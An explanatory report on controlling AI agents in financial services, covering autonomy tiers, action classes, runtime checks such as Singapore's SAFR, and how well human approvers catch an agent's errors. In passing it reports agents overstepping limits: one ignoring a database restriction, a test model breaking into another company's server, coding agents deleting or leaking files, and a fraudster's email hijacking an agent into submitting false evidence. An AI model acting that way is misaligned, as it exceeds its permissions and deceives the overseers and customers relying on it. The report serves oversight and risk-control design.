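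| Tier | What the agent does | Who takes over | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests, but cannot act | Nobody has to, because a person is already doing the task | Drafts a summary of an earnings call, which an analyst publishes |
| T1 | Helps with single actions, each of which a person starts | That person | Drafts one client email, which a manager edits and sends |
| T2 | Carries out a task of several steps, while a person approves every material action | The person who approves | Fills in a loan application and pauses before each change to a system |
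| T3 | Handles the whole task, and asks for help when it is unsure or meets a listed hazard | A person, after a handoff | Closes low-scoring alerts about suspicious trades and escalates unfamiliar patterns |
| T4 | Acts without approval at the time, while software blocks anything out of bounds | The system, by going into a tested safe state; a person hears about it afterwards | Approves or declines card payments within milliseconds |

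An agent gets the status U, for "unprofiled", if the firm can't say where the agent's limits are or who takes over. The firm must then fix the gap, suspend the agent, or record that it accepts a high risk.

T2 is the human-in-the-loop arrangement, in which a person reviews and approves an action before it takes effect. The bank decides which actions are material enough to need approval. One bank might treat a note in a customer's file as clerical, while another might want approval for it because later investigators will rely on it. If the reviewers approve everything without looking, Hsu and colleagues would class the agent as T3, whatever its software settings.

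A higher tier is not always riskier. A T3 agent hands its hardest cases to a person who may not have been following the work. With a T4 agent, nobody can take over, so the firm has to design the safe state in advance and test it. Hsu and colleagues argue that a well-built T4 agent can therefore be safer than a T3 agent whose human backup is unreliable.

That seems right for card payments, where the system can decline a purchase and the customer can use another card. Money-laundering alerts are harder. The obvious safe state is to leave the alert open, which does little harm for a day, but the reporting deadline keeps running for any suspicious activity the bank has already detected.

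### The setting

The operating setting covers the use, the data, the customers, the country and the consequences of failure. Hsu and colleagues list 52 candidate uses in financial services, from mortgage applications to margin calls, and expect the list to grow.

One approach divides the review of money-laundering alerts into two separate uses. The simpler use covers money that passes rapidly through an account and structuring, in which someone splits a large sum of cash into small deposits to avoid a report to the authorities. The harder use covers laundering through trade, terrorist financing, sanctions evasion and shell companies. The division makes sense because an agent can often see structuring in the account history, but to spot an inflated invoice for machinery, it would also need to know what the machinery is worth.

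The agent also has to notice when a case falls outside the setting it was tested in. For example, an alert may begin with a run of small cash deposits, but the file may show that the customer owns an import business with odd invoices. An agent that the bank has tested only on structuring should stop and pass the case to a person, even if it could write a fluent recommendation. This is hard because an agent that knows little about trade-based laundering may also be bad at recognising it.

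### Which actions the agent may take

Hsu and colleagues sort actions into twelve classes, ordered roughly by how hard they are to undo.

| Class | Action | Example | How hard to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Read | Open a case file | Nothing to undo |
| A2 | Analyse | Calculate a score | Nothing to undo |
| A3 | Draft for a person | Write a memo | Fully reversible |
| A4 | Recommend | Suggest escalating an alert | Fully reversible |
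| A5 | Write to internal records | Add a case note | Reversible |
| A6 | Commit a change internally | Close a case | Partly reversible |
| A7 | Communicate outside the firm | Write to a customer | Hard to reverse |
| A8 | Make a limited transaction | Block a card | Partly reversible |
| A9 | Move money | Release a wire transfer | Irreversible |
| A10 | File with a regulator | Report suspicious activity | Irreversible, with legal effect |
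| A11 | Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions | Irreversible, and adds to other risks |
| A12 | Delegate | Create another agent | Multiplies what the agent can do |

The order reflects both whether the bank can undo an action and how serious its consequences are. That is why blocking a card, which the bank can undo, ranks above sending a letter, which it can't. The last two classes are at the bottom because they can expand what the agent is able to do in all the others. For example, an agent that can change permissions may be able to give itself the right to move money.

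The table helps explain why an unattended agent that can only read files can be less risky than an assistant that drafts wire transfers for one-click approval. If the agent makes a mistake, the result is a wrong report. The assistant's draft is class A3 and fully reversible, but it becomes class A9 when the clerk approves it. If the assistant gets one account number in 500 wrong and the clerk handles 1,000 wires a month, the clerk will see about two wrong drafts a month. The bank may never recover the money from those the clerk misses.

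The bank should therefore classify the assistant by what happens after the click. *Frontier and agentic AI*, a discussion paper from the Dubai financial regulator (DFSA), supports this approach but sets no policy. It focuses on the deployed system rather than the model, and recommends controlling intended outcomes as well as permitted actions.

The comparison is limited because Hsu and colleagues leave data theft and leaks out of the table. An agent that can read every customer's file could do great harm if someone tricked it into sending those files elsewhere. Hsu and colleagues address this by recording other risk factors next to the tier, including how sensitive the data is, how many people the agent affects, and whether the firm has decided in advance which tools the agent can use.

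### The alert agent's full boundary

The boundary below is for the invented alert agent. It adapts Hsu and colleagues' example for a similar agent and adds some limits.

| Part | Limit |
|---|---|
| Deployment (D) | One stated version of the model, its instructions and its tools, running in the bank's case-management system, with one named owner |
| Autonomy tier (T) | T2: the agent works through each alert and recommends closing or escalating it; an analyst decides before anything happens to the alert |
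| Setting (O) | 10,000 alerts a month about retail customers in one country, for suspected structuring or rapid movement of money |
| Permitted (A⁺) | Read the customer's file, payment history and screening results; look up bank policy; analyse them; draft its reasoning; recommend closing or escalating |
| Prohibited (A⁻) | Close or escalate an alert itself; file a report with the authorities; contact the customer or anyone else outside the bank; freeze an account; move money; share customer data outside the case; change its own access; create or instruct other agents |
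| Controls (C) | Read-only credentials that cover only the case in hand; an approval step that the agent cannot skip; a tamper-proof log of what it read and wrote; a switch with which the owner can stop it |
| Out of scope | Trade-based laundering, terrorist financing, sanctions evasion and complex shell companies; business customers; other countries; any version with looser controls |

The example from Hsu and colleagues prohibits closing cases, filing reports and contacting customers, among other actions, but it neither permits nor prohibits moving money, changing permissions or creating other agents. The safest rule is that the agent may do only what the bank has permitted. The draft comes close to this rule, since it treats a credential that allows actions outside A⁺ as a failure.

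An explicit list of prohibitions is still useful under that rule. Testers can try to make the agent do each thing on the list. If a manager later wants the agent to close alerts by itself, somebody has to remove that prohibition from a document the owner signed.

The 10,000 alerts include only those within the agent's scope. The bank has to send out-of-scope alerts to investigators who know about trade finance or sanctions. If it has no such investigators, it will be tempted to widen the agent's scope without testing the agent on the new cases.

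This boundary limits the kind of harm the agent's mistakes can cause, but it doesn't make the agent's recommendations more accurate. The agent can't freeze the wrong account, for instance, or write to a launderer about the investigation, which would be a crime in many countries. It can still recommend closing the alert on a launderer while reading and doing only what it is allowed to, and all 100 of its monthly mistakes happen inside the boundary.

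### Enforcing the limits while the agent runs

An instruction is a weak limit on an agent because the agent may not follow it. In the DBS data chief's example, the agent ignored an instruction to use only one of two databases. A credential that opened only the permitted database would have kept it out of the other.

Besanson (2026) argues that firms still commonly put their controls in prompts, dashboards or documents written afterwards, so they check an obligation only after the agent has acted. Besanson instead proposes a gate before the action, a monitor during it, an audit after it, and a way to pass problems to people.

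Restricted credentials are the most basic control. The alert agent's credential could open one customer's file for the length of one review and then expire. If the agent tried to open another file, the database would refuse the request. The firm can go further and leave out a dangerous tool altogether. An agent with no means of sending email, for example, can't write to a customer, whatever the reason. Charltons Quantum's *Singapore*, a legal commentary, describes such an action as "structurally unavailable rather than merely prohibited".

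An agent that moves money also needs caps on the size of each payment, the total amount it sends and how quickly it makes payments. With only a $50,000 cap per payment, an agent could send out $980,000 in 20 payments of $49,000. With all three caps, it could still send $40,000 to a fraudster.

Any of these controls can fail, so Hsu and colleagues want firms to use several kinds and test them together. Their catalogue has 55 controls, including caps, isolation from live systems, and a tested way to shut the agent down. Their draft cites a July 2026 incident, in which an OpenAI test model broke into another company's server, as evidence that even the teams running agents don't always know what those agents can reach.

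Traditional bank controls can let a wrong payment through. Access rights determine whether an agent may use the payment system, but an agent with access can still propose the wrong amount or recipient. Separation of duties prevents the same person from starting and approving a payment, but it doesn't guarantee that the payment sent is the one the approver saw. *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (Gong, Samawi and Medda, 2026) proposes to address both problems with a separate program that checks each proposed transaction against fixed rules. If the transaction passes, the program issues a permission that works once, expires soon, and is valid only for that exact transaction.

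They tested this design on 36 unauthorised transactions, with faults such as a swapped recipient, an expired mandate or a missing approval. Without any check, all 36 went through. When the software that ran the agent also did the checking, 20 went through. The separate program stopped all 36. Each arrangement let through eight legitimate transactions. The test used prepared cases and no live AI model, which makes the results less impressive. As the researchers point out, a mandatory check should stop every case it was built to stop. The test gives a good reason to keep the check outside the agent's own software, but it doesn't measure how often real agents attempt such transactions.

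### SAFR, Singapore's design for checking actions

SAFR (Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime), the framework that MAS proposed in July 2026, is a design for this kind of check. "Runtime" here means the moment when the agent tries to act. PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* (2026) names the eight firms that helped write the framework: Ant International, Circle, HSBC, JPMorganChase, Manulife, Mastercard, OCBC and Visa.

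Under SAFR, software checks an agent's decision before other systems carry it out. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes the software's four components. Suppose the payment agent is about to send $40,000 to the supplier whose account number changed yesterday. It must first submit a record of the proposed payment, the reason for it and the supporting evidence. The identity component checks that the request comes from an agent in the bank's register. If so, the disposition engine looks up the relevant rules in the controls repository, which holds the bank's policies, legal requirements and the customer's own instructions. The engine then picks one of four outcomes, and an audit log records the decision.

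| Outcome | What happens | A payment for which a bank might choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-execute | The action goes ahead | $300 to an electricity company that the customer has paid for five years |
| Observe | The action goes ahead, and the system flags it for monitoring | $2,000 to the same company |
| Escalate | The action waits for a person | $40,000 to a supplier with a new account number |
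| Deny | The system blocks the action | $4 million, when the agent's limit is $50,000 |

The payments in the table are invented, and each firm sets its own thresholds. *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026) lists five factors for setting them: whether the firm can reverse the action, how much money is at stake, how badly the action could affect customers, how sensitive regulators are about it, and how unusual it is. Boksic's company, Treblle, sells software that records the traffic between computer systems, and Boksic argues that banks need such records before they can use SAFR. The factors are still useful, and the first one shows a problem with the "observe" outcome. Flagging a case note is reasonable because somebody can correct it later, but flagging a wire transfer after it has left doesn't recover the money.

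A more serious weakness is that the engine may depend on what the agent reports. If a fraudster's email contains hidden instructions that take over the agent, the agent may submit a tidy record full of false evidence. Boksic writes that the SAFR paper acknowledges this risk. According to Fintech News Singapore, firms can either have the agent produce the record itself or install a gateway that intercepts the agent's requests to other systems. A gateway makes it harder to falsify the amount and the account number, because it handles the actual request, but it can't verify that the supplier really changed banks.

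Fintech News Singapore reports that SAFR is meant for agents that act on their own, so it would do little for the alert agent, which currently only makes recommendations. If the bank later let the agent close alerts, the engine could confirm that an alert was of a permitted type, but not that the customer was honest.

Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that SAFR is not regulatory guidance or a supervisory expectation, and does not anticipate future guidance. Charltons Quantum nevertheless tells firms to assume that inspectors will ask about SAFR. It bases this plausible prediction on earlier voluntary frameworks from MAS, which came to shape how MAS supervises firms.

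Banks also have to deal with their customers' agents. On 19 November 2026 MAS said it would support a "Know Your Agent" protocol, which a bank could use to establish an agent's identity, authority and mandate before deciding what to let it do. Some people already give agents the passwords to their financial accounts. *MAS to develop Know Your Agent protocol for finance* (Tan, 2026) reports that MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, advised against this. If an agent logs in with a customer's password, the bank may be unable to tell it from the customer, and then can't apply any limits meant for agents.

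### Where limits fail

A firm can't easily write down A⁺ if the agent picks its tools as it works. Stripe, the payments company, has an internal platform that connects an agent service to more than 1,000 skills and tools. A thousand tools can be combined into more than eight trillion sets of five, so nobody can test every combination. Testing each tool separately isn't enough either. A tool that exports a customer list and a tool that uploads files to a website may each be acceptable, but together they can leak the list.

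Hsu and colleagues would let agents choose tools only from a closed register of approved ones, with a record of the tools available in each session and a limit on what any session can do. The firm then claims only that an agent can't exceed that limit, and no longer tries to describe exactly what it will do. This claim is weaker, but a bank has a better chance of enforcing it. Some banks with old computer systems may be unable to list an agent's tools. Hsu and colleagues say such an agent needs close scrutiny whatever its tier, and they have asked readers whether the method should accommodate it or just record a gap.

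Agents can also combine to do something that none of them is allowed to do alone. Suppose a records agent can edit suppliers' details but can't move money, while a payments agent can pay any supplier on file up to $50,000 but can't edit the details. A fraudster's email gets the records agent to change an account number, and the payments agent then sends $40,000 to the new account. The bank has paid a thief even though both agents stayed within their limits. Banks separate the same duties between people, but a clerk might remember the supplier and wonder about the change. The payments agent will probably accept the record unless somebody has designed it to check for suspicious changes.

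*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes a partial remedy. When an employee uses an agent to handle a customer's request, the agent could take an action only if the customer authorised it, the employee may take it and the task requires it. This would prevent an agent serving one customer from accessing another customer's account. But the rule would not stop the supplier fraud, because neither agent exceeded its authority.

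A rule about the outcome would work better. The bank could hold the first payment to any account whose number had changed in the past ten days, whoever changed it. Hsu and colleagues likewise want firms to set a boundary for the whole group of agents and test the group as one system. But someone has to think of the dangerous combinations first. The longest chain that DBS describes has 80 agents, which form 3,160 pairs, and some dangerous combinations will involve three or more agents.

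Even the inventory is difficult when employees can build their own agents on a platform. A reviewer who spent one hour on each of the 10,000 personal agents at DBS would need more than five years, and by then most would have changed. Hsu and colleagues propose that the firm set a boundary for the platform. The platform's software would cap every agent's autonomy tier, block certain classes of action, and keep each session from reaching data it isn't authorized to access. Each agent would inherit those limits, and the firm could generate most of its paperwork automatically.

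This is probably the only approach that could keep up with 10,000 agents, but it depends on the platform's limits. If one agent gets past them, that disproves the claim for the platform and for every agent that relies on it. Hsu and colleagues admit that nobody has yet worked out how to attack-test such a platform at scale. The inherited limits also don't show whether any particular agent does its job well. And if the platform's standard credential gives too much access, all 10,000 agents will have the same fault, even though each agent's own paperwork may look in order.

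## What human approval adds

In the invented example, an analyst must approve or reject each of the alert agent's 10,000 monthly recommendations before anything happens to the alert. The bank wants this human-in-the-loop arrangement to catch the agent's errors, make somebody responsible for each decision, and produce a record of approvals that helps it decide whether to give the agent more freedom later.

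Approval can serve one of these purposes without serving the others. An analyst who clicks "approve" all day puts a name on every decision but may not catch any errors, and the record will then look like a long run of correct recommendations.

### How many errors get through

The catch rate is the share of wrong proposals that a human reviewer detects. It determines how much of the agent's error rate survives the review:

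errors that get through = error rate × (1 − catch rate)

The alert agent makes 100 wrong recommendations a month. If the analysts catch 80% of them, 20 get through, and if they catch 20%, 80 get through. The bank therefore can't work out from the agent's error rate alone how many wrong decisions it is making.

| Catch rate | Errors caught | Errors that get through | Error rate the approval log suggests |
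|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 20 | 0.8% |
| 60% | 60 | 40 | 0.6% |
| 20% | 20 | 80 | 0.2% |
| 0% | 0 | 100 | 0% |

The last column shows what the bank would conclude if it took every approval as proof that the agent was right. The agent looks more accurate when analysts miss more of its errors. At a 20% catch rate, its error rate appears to be one-fifth of the true rate, and a manager could present that log in good faith as a reason to let the agent close alerts by itself. The log supports that decision only if the bank has measured the catch rate some other way.

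Analysts can also overturn correct recommendations. The agent gets 9,900 alerts right each month, and if the analysts wrongly reverse 1% of those, they add 99 errors. Even if they caught 80% of the agent's 100 errors, the bank would end the month with 119 wrong decisions, 19 more than the agent made by itself. The result might still be better for the bank if most of the new errors are needless escalations.

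### What an analyst has time for

Suppose the bank has 20 analysts who each work 20 days a month and review 25 alerts a day. In an eight-hour day, that leaves about 19 minutes per alert, which is enough for a proper review. But working through an alert from scratch takes only 20 minutes, so the bank saves almost no analyst time.

To save labour, the bank needs the review to be much quicker than the original work. Lijo (2026) points out in *Counting the Bandages* that checking time limits the gain, however good the AI is. If an alert used to take twenty minutes and a proper check takes five, an analyst can handle at most four times as many alerts as before.

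If the volume rises tenfold and the bank hires nobody, each analyst sees 250 alerts a day and has less than two minutes for each. Lijo models checking as a search, in which the chance of finding an existing error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. With Lijo's illustrative κ of five minutes, an analyst with 19 minutes would catch 98% of errors and an analyst with just under two minutes would catch 32%. The agent's errors rise from 100 to 1,000 a month, but the errors analysts miss rise from about 2 to about 680. Nobody has fitted this formula to money-laundering analysts, so the numbers are only an illustration, but a tenth of the time seems unlikely to give the same catch rate.

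Checking less can also be a sensible response to a good agent. In Lijo's model, a worker weighs the time spent checking against the time somebody will later lose to a missed error. Checking isn't worthwhile if the AI's error rate is below κ/(c − R), where c is the time lost to a missed error and R is the time needed to fix an error that the worker finds. If ten hours are lost to a missed error and a repair takes ten minutes, that threshold is 0.85%. The alert agent's error rate is 1%, just above it, so the ideal worker would spend about 50 seconds on each alert and catch only 15% of the errors. If 100 hours were lost to a missed error, the same worker would spend about 12 minutes on each alert and catch 92%.

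An analyst who misses a launderer suffers none of the resulting harm. If the bank judges analysts by how fast they clear the queue, they have a strong incentive to act as if that harm were small.

The model also implies that, as long as the AI's error rate stays above the threshold, the number of errors that get through doesn't depend on how good the AI is, because the worker checks less as the AI improves. With a threshold of 0.85%, about 85 errors get through per 10,000 alerts whether the agent makes 1,000 errors or 100. The catch rate therefore falls from about 92% to 15% as the agent improves from 1,000 errors to 100. A bank that measured an 80% catch rate when its agent was wrong 10% of the time can't assume the rate is still 80% now that the agent is wrong 1% of the time.

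### Whether reviewers become less careful

Habituation is the decline in a reviewer's scrutiny after many routine approvals. The best recent data come from software, where AI agents propose changes to a program and people decide whether to accept them. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such proposals in public projects, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months. It compared the earliest tenth of each person's reviews with the latest tenth. Approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments on the code.

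Another explanation is that the code may have improved. The developers of the main agents in the study all updated them during 2025, and Yu and colleagues can't rule this out because they had no direct measure of code quality. They give three reasons to doubt it. Approvals followed a reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, the proposals didn't get smaller, and approvals of code written by people in the same projects fell over the same months.

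Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The comparison with human code shows that reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything, but the same difference could appear if the agents were improving and the people weren't. Reviewers could have left fewer comments because they paid less attention or because they found fewer problems. The finding about experience is harder to attribute to better agents, although each reviewer gained experience over the same period in which the agents may have improved. Habituation probably accounts for part of the change, but how much is unknown.

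Even the latest reviewers approved fewer than half of the proposals, so they were hardly rubber-stamping. Bank analysts may be more prone to habituation, because an analyst who wrongly closes an alert on a money launderer may never find out, whereas a programmer who approves bad code often does when the program breaks.

Some users of coding agents have given up reviewing what the agents do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing people's files, for example by deleting or leaking them. Failures of user review contributed to the misuse in 105 of the reports. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts in one session. In 31, including some of the same 80, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action. A prompt might ask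 for permission to run a setup script without showing what the script would do.

These reports can't be used to calculate a catch rate. People don't post online about the times they read a prompt and clicked "no", and 83 of the 290 reports describe weaknesses that had not been shown to cause harm. But the 31 uninformative prompts point to a problem that more careful reviewing wouldn't solve. If the alert agent's screen shows only "Recommend closing: activity consistent with customer profile", even a diligent analyst has nothing to check without opening the file. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, found that reviewers approved fewer unsafe actions when the screen gave them more information about what the action would do.

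### What experiments have found

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates automation bias with a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if the correction took extra effort, or if they already thought well of AI. Many approval screens also make it harder to disagree than to agree. If a bank's alert analyst can agree with one click but has to write a paragraph to disagree, the extra work discourages the analyst from correcting errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring a written reason for agreement as well.

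Expertise only partly protects people against automation bias. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports an experiment in which seeing a recommendation made people more likely to say yes but no better at telling right cases from wrong ones. Experts were as susceptible to this shift as novices. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, AI improved performance overall, but automation bias appeared in about 7% of cases. Time pressure didn't make it more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors more serious.

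Other studies have found little or no automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, who earn more by finishing quickly. The effect was much weaker, or absent, when experts did tasks that resembled their real work. This should somewhat reassure banks, whose analysts are experts doing their own jobs. But a short experiment can't show how analysts behave after reviewing thousands of alerts.

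The experiment closest to banking, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, produced a more complicated result. In 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 banking and human-resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a loan or a job. Some had no AI, some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some had a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

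The warning made no visible difference. Participants followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one, and it moved their choices against women and Italians. But even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

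These professionals rejected a great deal of advice but were no better at rejecting the bad advice, so a bank can't treat a high rejection rate as proof that its reviewers are catching errors. The experiment used small payments and thin descriptions of strangers, so loan officers with full files might do better. EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarised the study for the European Commission, nevertheless concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

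Explanations from the AI don't reliably help people catch its errors. The FCA's *Credit where credit is due* tested whether consumers could spot errors in AI-assisted credit decisions, and found that the effect of each explanation depended on the kind of error. A screen that helps a bank's analysts notice wrong data may not help them notice bad reasoning.

People also miss many errors when no AI is involved. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that 203 expert reviewers of a scientific paper found about a third of its ten major errors, and 68% of the reviewers missed that the results didn't support the conclusions. In another trial, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine errors, or 29%, and short training helped only a little. At that rate, reviewers would miss 71 of the alert agent's 100 errors. Scientific papers are harder to read than alerts, but it is optimistic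 for a bank to assume an 80% catch rate without testing it.

### Robo-signing

American banks have already had a scandal over approvals that were only formalities. In many states, a lender must go to court to take a borrower's home. To prove the debt, it normally files an affidavit, an employee's sworn statement that they know the facts from the lender's records. After the 2008 financial crisis, foreclosures rose so fast that mortgage companies set up teams to sign these affidavits in bulk.

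Jeffrey Stephan ran such a team at GMAC Mortgage. He testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month and checked little in them beyond the sums owed. That is about one a minute over 20 eight-hour days. The press called the practice robo-signing. In autumn 2010, GMAC and several large banks suspended foreclosures while they reviewed their paperwork. In 2012, the five largest mortgage companies agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states over robo-signing and other abuses.

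When federal regulators examined about 2,800 foreclosure files, they found that the borrowers were seriously behind on their loans. But they also found foreclosures that should not have gone ahead, such as those where the borrower was protected by bankruptcy or by the law covering active-duty service members. A person who read the file might have stopped those. The companies were in trouble even where the debt was real, because their employees had sworn to reviews that had not happened.

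An analyst who reviews alerts doesn't swear an oath, so the legal position is different, but the bank may be worse off in practice. If the analyst writes "reviewed customer file and payment history", and the system log shows that they approved the recommendation after four seconds without opening either, the bank has created a false record and kept the log that proves it false.

Robo-signing also shows why a signature is a poor way to assign responsibility. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, responsibility makes sense when somebody can trace the system's behaviour to a person who understood it and could influence it. An analyst with 250 alerts a day can't meaningfully do either, but the manager who set that number can, so a supervisor investigating a missed launderer should want to know the manager's name as well as the analyst's.

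### How a bank can test its approvals

The bank can start with its logs. Hsu and colleagues suggest tracking how long reviewers take, how often they edit proposals and how often they reject them, and checking a sample of reviews for quality. The bank should measure the time an analyst actively spends on the file. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the typical delay before a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours as reviewers gained experience, but most of that was probably queueing.

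Log data can expose the worst cases, such as an analyst who approves everything within five seconds, but they are much less useful for telling good reviewers from mediocre ones. At 25 alerts a day, an analyst sees 500 a month, and the agent's recommendation is wrong on about five of them. An analyst who catches 80% of errors will reject about four recommendations, and one who catches 20% will reject about one. By chance, the better analyst will reject one or none in roughly one month out of eleven, and the worse analyst will reject two or more in roughly one month out of four. An excellent agent should also lead to a very low rejection rate.

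The bank can directly measure how often analysts catch the system's errors by planting some. It takes an old alert whose correct answer it knows and has the system present a wrong recommendation with plausible reasoning. The analyst reviews it along with the other alerts. If the analyst approves it, the system blocks the approval before it has any effect, and the bank records a miss. Airports test security staff similarly, by projecting images of weapons onto the X-rays of real bags.

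Suppose the bank plants 100 errors and the analysts catch 60. The estimated catch rate is 60%, with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 4.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly 50% to 70%, so between 30 and 50 of the agent's 100 real errors probably get through each month. To narrow the range to five points either way, the bank would need to plant about 370 errors.

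If 100 planted errors are split evenly among 20 analysts, each gets five. An analyst who catches three of the five could have a true catch rate anywhere from 15% to 95%, so the bank can use the test to assess the team but not individual analysts. Hsu and colleagues want labour protections and safeguards against using such tests to punish people, and this uncertainty is another reason for the bank to agree.

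The confidence interval accounts for chance, but not for the possibility that planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, which is likely if the person who invents them picks obvious mistakes. Planting 100 errors also roughly doubles the share of wrong recommendations that analysts see. This may keep the analysts alert, but then the measured catch rate may hold only while the bank keeps planting errors.

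To find mistakes that nobody thought to plant, the bank can have experienced investigators redo a random sample of approved alerts without seeing the agent's recommendation. Redoing 500 alerts takes about 167 hours. The investigators would expect to find one missed error if the catch rate is 80% and four if it is 20%, so estimating the catch rate this way takes a lot of their time. But each error they find got past an analyst, and the bank can model its next planted errors on it.

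*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, suggests comparing how reviewers handle the same past cases with plenty of time and under their normal workload. If a bank's reviewers catch 90% with plenty of time and 40% under their normal workload, they know how to do the job and need fewer alerts. If they catch 40% both times, they need training or better information. The report also recommends that firms set a maximum review load in advance, and slow the agents down or add reviewers when the load exceeds it. For the alert agent, that could mean a cap of 60 alerts per analyst per day, which a manager couldn't quietly raise to 250 when the queue grew.

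### When approval no longer counts

A bank that finds its analysts approving an agent's actions reflexively also has a problem with its paperwork, which places the agent in autonomy tier T2, where a person approves every material action. If the approval logs show consistently reflexive acceptance, Hsu and colleagues would move the agent to T3, where a person steps in only when the agent asks for help.

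The proposal makes sense because when analysts approve every recommendation by reflex, the agent is in practice making the decisions, such as whether to close an alert. The EU's Court of Justice reasoned similarly about credit scores in the SCHUFA case.

If the invented agent were reclassified as T3, Hsu and colleagues would want the bank to test its handoff to an analyst. The bank would have to show that the agent asks for help in the right cases, that an analyst responds in time, and that the analyst gets the information needed to take over. The agent would fail because it gives a recommendation on every alert and never asks for help. The bank would then have to build and test a handoff, restore proper review, or stop using the agent.

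Nobody yet knows where to draw the line between T2 and T3. Hsu and colleagues say that their indicators need testing in the field, and that it is an open question whether tests of complacency predict how reviewers handle unusual real cases. A minimum catch rate for planted errors would be a better threshold than an approval rate, which can't serve as the line because even a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of the alert agent's recommendations. The bank would have to plant enough errors to make the result convincing. If it required a catch rate of at least 50%, catching 60 out of 100 would only just support the claim that a reviewer meets that minimum.

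A fixed threshold would also encourage people to game it. Analysts who know that fast approvals look bad can leave the file open without reviewing it, and analysts who need more rejections can reject a few harmless recommendations. The payments or compliance department that runs the agent would have a reason to plant easy errors, because losing T2 status would cost it money, so someone outside that department should choose the errors.

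### Why an imperfect check can be worth keeping

Human approval can be worth keeping even when it misses most errors. A 20% catch rate still stops 20 wrong decisions a month. At two minutes per alert, the review takes about 333 hours, or 17 hours for each error caught. Redoing all 10,000 alerts would take 3,333 hours, or 33 hours per error even if it caught all 100. The quick review can therefore be a better use of analysts' time than the thorough one, provided that each error it catches would have created more than 17 hours of work for the bank or the public.

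Human approval is also a good way to detect sudden failures. The alert agent handles 500 alerts a day. If it gets 1% of them wrong and the analysts catch 20% of those errors, they reject about one recommendation a day. If an update to the underlying model raised the error rate to 30%, the same analysts would reject about 30 a day, and somebody would notice within hours. They would probably not notice an increase from 1% to 1.5%, because they would still reject only one or two a day.

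An approval step also lets the bank stop an action that it couldn't undo, but only if reviewers have the power to intervene. Reid and colleagues want reviewers to be able to stop an agent, pause the work or switch to manual operation. They also recommend keeping some decisions for people alone, so that reviewers stay engaged and keep their skills. If the alert analysts worked through 500 alerts a month without the agent's help, they would stay in practice in case the bank had to switch it off. The bank could also run the agent on the same 500 alerts, compare the answers and have a senior investigator settle the disagreements. This would give it an estimate of the agent's error rate that doesn't depend on the approval log.

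The bank needs such an estimate before it gives the agent more autonomy. Reid and colleagues suggest that firms might build up evidence about an agent over time, as they would with an apprentice, though they add that the comparison is imperfect because nobody can punish an AI or hold it answerable. Under Lijo's model, a firm must check 352 pieces of an AI's work and find no errors to be 95% confident that its error rate is below 0.85%. Those 352 approvals are very weak evidence if reviewers only glanced at the work.

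A second AI could cost less than a human reviewer, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families that shared so many errors that their votes were equivalent to about two independent ones. AI reviewers can also miss errors when they are told the drafter is more reliable than it is. Lijo had an AI check drafts that another AI had written from company filings. When Lijo understated the drafter's error rate tenfold, the reviewer let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of drafts, compared with none when it was given the true rate. Even a mediocre human reviewer may add more than another AI if the human catches different errors.

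The strongest argument against requiring human approval for every action is that reviewers have limited attention. In a simulation, Turan (2026, *Oversight Has a Capacity*) found that sending every action to a reviewer who gets tired can be less safe than sending fewer actions.

The alert bank could use the same 333 hours differently. Suppose it can identify the 2,000 hardest alerts, and that these contain 60 of the 100 errors. Spending ten minutes on each would take the same total time as spending two minutes on all 10,000. By Lijo's formula, with κ still at five minutes, the analysts would catch about 52 errors instead of 33. But the other 8,000 alerts would have no human approval, so the bank would need a new operating boundary for them and would have to accept missing the 40 errors they contain each month. The bank would also have to identify the hard alerts correctly.

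## What performance measurement can show

A bank can find out how often its AI agent is wrong through outcomes analysis, which compares decisions with what then happened. SR 26-2, issued by the Federal Reserve and the other US banking agencies, recommends this method even for models bought from suppliers, who may keep the code and data secret. It also works for agents, because the bank doesn't need to know how a system produced its answers.

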